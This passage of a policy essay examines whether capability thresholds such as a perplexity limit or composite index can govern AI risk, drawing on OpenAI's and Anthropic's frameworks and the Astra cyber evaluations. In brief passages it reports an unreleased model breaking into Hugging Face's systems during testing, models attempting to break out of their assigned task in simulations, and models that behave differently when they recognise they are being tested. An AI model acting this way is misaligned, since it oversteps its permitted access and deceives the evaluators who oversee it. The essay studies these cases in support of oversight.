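Here *g* is the model's general level, λ is how closely the ability follows it, and *u* is the part specific to that ability. If *g* and the ability are both in standard units, λ² is the share of the ability's variance that *g* explains. It is also the correlation between any two abilities with the same λ.

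A general factor that explains most of the variance seems to support using one number, but the share it explains depends on the sample. Suppose λ is 0.9 for every ability. In a sample that runs from weak early models to the latest ones, *g* varies widely, and the general factor explains 81 per cent of the variance. If a regulator compares only the leading models of one season, the standard deviation of *g* might be 0.3 times as large. The shared part would then have a variance of 0.81 × 0.09 = 0.073, while the specific part would still have a variance of 0.19. The general factor would explain only 0.073 / 0.263, or about 28 per cent.

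Suppose that a harm has ten pathways, each needing average ability or better at a different skill, and that the specific parts are independent and follow a bell curve. Their standard deviation is √0.19, or about 0.44. A model half a unit below average in general ability has about a 15 per cent chance of reaching the dangerous level on any given skill, and about an 80 per cent chance on at least one of the ten. For a model two units below average, the chance of reaching it on at least one is about 1 in 5,000. Developers can therefore use a general measure to clear models that are far behind, but it is a poor guide to models near the dangerous level, which are the ones they need to decide about.

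Anyone relying on these figures also assumes that future models will resemble past ones. Abilities have risen together partly because developers have trained their models on broad data, and a developer can choose to do otherwise. A model built only to design proteins might score close to zero on a general index and still be the most useful tool for one step of a harm, so its low score would be falsely reassuring. Conversely, a developer might leave virology out of a model's training data. If that works, the model will be worse at virology but its general score will barely change, so the index will overstate that danger. In the formula, both developers have changed *u* on purpose, and correlations among earlier models don't limit how far they can change it.

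Pressure to score well can also break the correlation. If customers or investors reward a high score, a developer can train on tasks that closely resemble the benchmarks, and the score will rise faster than the abilities it used to indicate. A safety limit on the score creates the opposite incentive, because a developer then gains by lowering the score without reducing the abilities.

### The dispute over perplexity

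In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a general measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and there are *N* tokens, then

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of data.

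In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a reason to expect one number to cover many abilities. He thinks the seemingly separate techniques behind different AI skills mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict or, equivalently, compress data. Progress in that process should then improve almost every ability. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, even though they help its competitors.

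The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of roughly 2.7 and 2.1.

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. This is more modest than a fixed mapping because it doesn't assign a level of risk to each value of the loss. Instead, progress in monitoring makes a limit safe to cross. He also concedes four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Companies' figures are hard to compare, the loss is only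 distantly related to tests that anyone can act on, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he publishes Anthropic's loss curve and calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the other two. Developers can shift the loss figure by changing how they train or test a model, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

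The report also includes some of Kaplan's figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

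The many-pathways objection also applies to general capability. A developer can reach a given level of it through better pretraining or more reinforcement learning, and loss reflects only the first. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws on advanced AI rely too heavily on pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap.

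Kaplan's evidence counts against perplexity as the only general measure, but not against general measures themselves, because the AECI is also one. According to oaoage, Kaplan plans to combine a measure of overall capability with two indicators that each concern a particular danger: the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Comparing and gaming the figure

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the absolute values can't be compared. Loss per token also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* tested 19 models and found that differences in tokenization can change perplexity by up to 21.6 per cent. Larsen and colleagues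 think this problem is manageable, because an outside body could make a single test set for all the companies to use.

Gaming is harder to prevent. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, and with an unusual training method it may be unclear what counts as gaming.

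A lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the measure need not favour the more accurate of two models, because it also depends on how confident they are. Suppose a test has two options per question. One model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question, so it is always right and its average loss is 0.51. Another gives the right option 0.95 on nine questions out of ten and 0.05 on the tenth. It is right only 90 per cent of the time, but its average loss is lower, at 0.35.

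Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, as one measure among several and with a reasonable third party to judge compliance. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place and then use them all at once when it ended.

### A trend and a particular deployment

Loss has advantages for tracking the pace of progress. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki expects another set of new capabilities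 at around 0.68 to 0.70, so the difference matters to anyone responsible for safeguards.

The warning could still fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining. A regulator who watched only the loss would have seen little progress. A composite index would have shown much of what the regulator missed. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The acceleration in loss is also uncertain, because OpenAI's test set is small and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement.

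A sudden change in either measure is a good reason to run more specific tests before the next release, but neither measure shows how much harm that release will do. OpenAI, for example, takes its loss figure before anyone has trained the model to refuse requests, connected it to tools or given it to users. To estimate the harm, a developer still has to work through the separate threat models.

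## Whether a safety rule needs a lawful mapping

All the replies so far try to improve the mapping from capability to risk. A developer could instead reply that a safety rule doesn't need a lawful mapping. Nobody has a law that links the amount of smoke in a kitchen to the damage a fire will do, and burnt toast often sets off smoke alarms. People install the alarms anyway, because a false alarm does little harm and a fire can do a great deal. On this view, a capability threshold is also a trigger, used to decide when to add safeguards or study a model further, and it only has to be right often enough to be worth following.

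### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Suppose that safeguards cost 1 unit and reliably prevent a loss of 50 units. If the chance of that loss without safeguards is *p*, the expected loss from leaving them out is 50*p*. The developer should add them when 50*p* is greater than 1, or *p* is greater than 0.02. In general, the cut-off is the cost of the safeguards divided by the loss they prevent.

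In the invented harm from earlier, the same level of model knowledge gave a different risk for each group of users:

| Users | Chance of harm | Expected loss if the harm costs 50 | Expected loss if the harm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.035 | 1.75 | 0.35 |
| Mixed group | 0.098 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| Experts | 0.35 | 17.5 | 3.5 |

If the loss from the harm is 50, every expected loss is above 1, so the developer should add safeguards whoever the users are, even though the risk varies tenfold. If the loss is 10, the cut-off rises to 0.1. The developer should then add safeguards for experts but not for novices or the mixed group, whose risk is just below the cut-off. A fixed trigger no longer works, because the right decision depends on the deployment.

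Real safeguards prevent only some of the harm. If they prevent half of a harm of size 50, adding them reduces the expected harm by 25*p*, so the cut-off doubles to 0.04. The novices' risk of 0.035 is then too low to justify the safeguards.

The same arithmetic shows when a threshold should lead to further study. Suppose the harm costs 10 and the users are equally likely to be all novices or all experts. The average risk is 0.1925, so the expected loss is 1.925 and the developer should pay 1 for safeguards. If it could first find out who the users are, it would pay for safeguards only for experts and accept an expected loss of 0.35 for novices. The average cost would fall from 1 to 0.675, so it is worth spending up to 0.325 to find out. If the harm costs 50, finding out is worth nothing, because the developer should add safeguards either way.

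### Which errors a trigger can tolerate

A developer that applies one rule to many models also has to consider how often the rule goes wrong. Suppose that 10 models out of 100 would each cause a loss of 50 without safeguards, and that safeguards again cost 1 per model. Test A identifies 9 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 40 safe ones. Test B identifies all 10 but wrongly flags 60 safe ones.

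| Rule | Models with safeguards | Harms missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard nothing | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Safeguard every model | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Follow Test A | 49 | 1 | 99 |
| Follow Test B | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Follow Test B, with one pathway overlooked | 69 | 1 | 119 |

Test B is the better trigger even though it makes 60 mistakes and Test A makes only 41, because one missed harm costs as much as safeguards for 50 models. A test saves money compared with safeguarding every model only if fewer than 1 in 50 of the models it clears are dangerous. Test A clears 51 models, one of which is dangerous, so it saves very little.

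The many-pathways objection explains the last row. Test B will miss a dangerous model if that model causes harm through a pathway the test's designers overlooked. A trigger can work without a law, but a single overlooked pathway can make relying on it worse than safeguarding every model. A company also can't use this reply to claim that models below a threshold are safe, only that safeguarding them isn't worth the cost.

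For the worst harms, even that is hard to show. If a harm would cost a million times as much as the safeguards, they are worth adding whenever its probability is above one in a million. By the rule of thumb in the section on bottlenecks, a developer would need about three million failed attempts to be confident that the risk was lower than that. No test will include that many, so the developer has to add safeguards to every model that could plausibly contribute to the harm, or find another argument that the risk is low.

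OpenAI had a serious miss of its own in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since extended compulsory monitoring to all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI has in effect accepted many more false alarms to avoid another miss.

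### Why Anthropic moved away from preset levels

Under Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy, the company would apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeded certain levels of capability. In October 2024 it weakened the trigger for a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), reaching this level became a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

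A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic explained that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

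The thresholds still worked as triggers despite the ambiguity. When Anthropic was unsure, it applied the safeguards, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous content. The thresholds did little to persuade anyone else, though. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, it could use the evidence to convince other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty made the case weak. A company may fund its own precautions against a 2 per cent chance of harm, but its competitors will want better evidence before they spend money too.

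Another of Anthropic's reasons is that no company alone could provide the protections the policy's highest levels would have required. For example, RAND considers its strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will take help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, and that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them.

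These problems are separate from the multiple realizability objection. Even if a harm had only one pathway, it could still be hard to measure, and competitors would still have reasons not to wait for each other. Anthropic comes closest to the objection in explaining another change from 2024, when it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. Its reasons included that such tests "may miss emerging risks" and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve beforehand.

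The July 2026 version of the policy still contains capability thresholds, but Anthropic no longer attaches a fixed list of future safeguards to them because it found such lists "overly rigid". Anthropic instead recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong case for safety. At the lower of the two weapons thresholds, for example, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing the model. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if others don't.

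This is close to a safety case. A safety case concerns deployment "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), so it can take account of users, tools and safeguards. Anthropic admits that under this approach developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are good enough.

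### OpenAI's decision about Astra

OpenAI kept its thresholds, and in 2026 it had to act on the highest one. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model at the "Critical" level, it must also reduce them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The definition does not mention tools, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains it as what a model can do "with the right tools and access". The threshold therefore concerns the model's capability, not whether attackers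 will have the equipment.

OpenAI slowed Astra's release before it was sure that the model met this definition. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company said it was also pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and had begun monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the definition.

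Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all of them in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On that test, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

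Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that were both well protected. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This evidence matches the threshold's wording most closely, but the threshold refers to "many" systems and the experts' examples come from two, so OpenAI had to judge that Astra could do the same elsewhere. OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together and gave no cut-off score or formula for combining the results.

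After Astra reached the threshold, whether OpenAI could release it still depended on its safeguards. The company tested these against two pathways to severe cyber harm: misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model itself. In a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. In simulations designed to induce the models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI decided it had reduced the risk enough to release Astra, but at first allowed only a small group of testers to use its most advanced cyber abilities. It warned other users that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

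Later tests support the finding about Astra's capabilities. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. But AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and it cautions that the results do not reflect the models' performance in public deployment. The results are good evidence that the models need safeguards, but they don't show how much risk remains with safeguards on.

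OpenAI has announced that it will rewrite the framework, most of which dates from December 2023 and, in the company's view, no longer fits the systems it is building. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practices they require. It does not seem to have published a replacement yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still has separate tests for the High and Critical levels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as placing both GPT-6.2 models at the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biological and chemical threats.

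### Thresholds without a stated tolerance

To check whether a trigger is in the right place, an outsider needs to know how much risk the company will accept. In the example above, the cut-off was 0.02 or 0.1 depending on how severe the harm would be, and nobody could have worked out from the model's score which was right.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to both analyze pathways to harm and set risk thresholds. For each major risk, they must model how the harm could come about, using at least state-of-the-art methods and building on scenarios they have already developed, and estimate its likelihood and severity. They must then define measurable risk tiers in terms of the AI model's capabilities, and may also include the model's tendencies and the risk estimates. The code therefore allows a conditional mapping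 but requires it to include capability.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the code and a California law on AI transparency. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the High and Critical levels also matter for how it meets its legal duties.

In December 2025, SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that almost none had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Most had not specified a level of capability at which they would pause development. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Without a numerical limit on risk, nobody else can repeat the calculation behind a company's threshold, so the company can defend the threshold as a sensible trigger wherever it is set.

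### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

Fixed thresholds have advantages that don't depend on how well they predict risk. Anyone with access to the results can check whether a model scored above 40 per cent on a named test, but it is much harder to check whether a company's experts weighed a mass of evidence sensibly. A company also writes a fixed rule before it knows which of its products the rule will delay.

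A developer pays for its safeguards, but other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose a harm costs 50 in total and only 10 falls on the developer. If the developer decides case by case and counts only its own losses, its cut-off rises from 0.02 to 0.1. It will then leave out safeguards for the novices and the mixed group, even though society would be better off with them. A fixed trigger at 0.02 would prevent this if someone enforces it.

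Events in August 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) describes as the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. Fortune reports that the company had already committed, under its framework, to pausing if a model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had just published a report and concluded that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. The contrast is suggestive, but the companies were assessing different models, and OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident, so it might have paused without the rule.

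A written rule also leaves a company a lot of room for judgement. OpenAI's experts had to decide what counts as a "hardened" target and how many systems are "many", and the company itself decided when it had reduced the risk enough. A company can also change the rule. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced that promise with a policy that it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

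Still, reporters could notice that change because they could compare the new text with an earlier one. When a company relaxes its standards from one private judgement to the next, outsiders may never find out. Fixed rules therefore mainly make it hard to relax standards in secret, and they lose this advantage if a company makes its thresholds vague enough to fit any decision.

A more serious difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and he expects evaluations to become more misleading. If a model behaves differently under test, outsiders can confirm that its score is below the threshold and still be wrong about what it can do. Experts who look at more kinds of evidence have a better chance of noticing the problem.

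A company can combine the two approaches by fixing when it must make its case and leaving the content to judgement. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, whatever their scores. Anyone can check whether a report is late, and a deadline requires no mapping from capability to risk. But the chief executive and another senior officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic must seek outside review if its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, requests it. It must also do so if the report covers a model over its threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. This second condition still depends on a capability threshold, which Anthropic has revised twice since February because it has proved hard to define.
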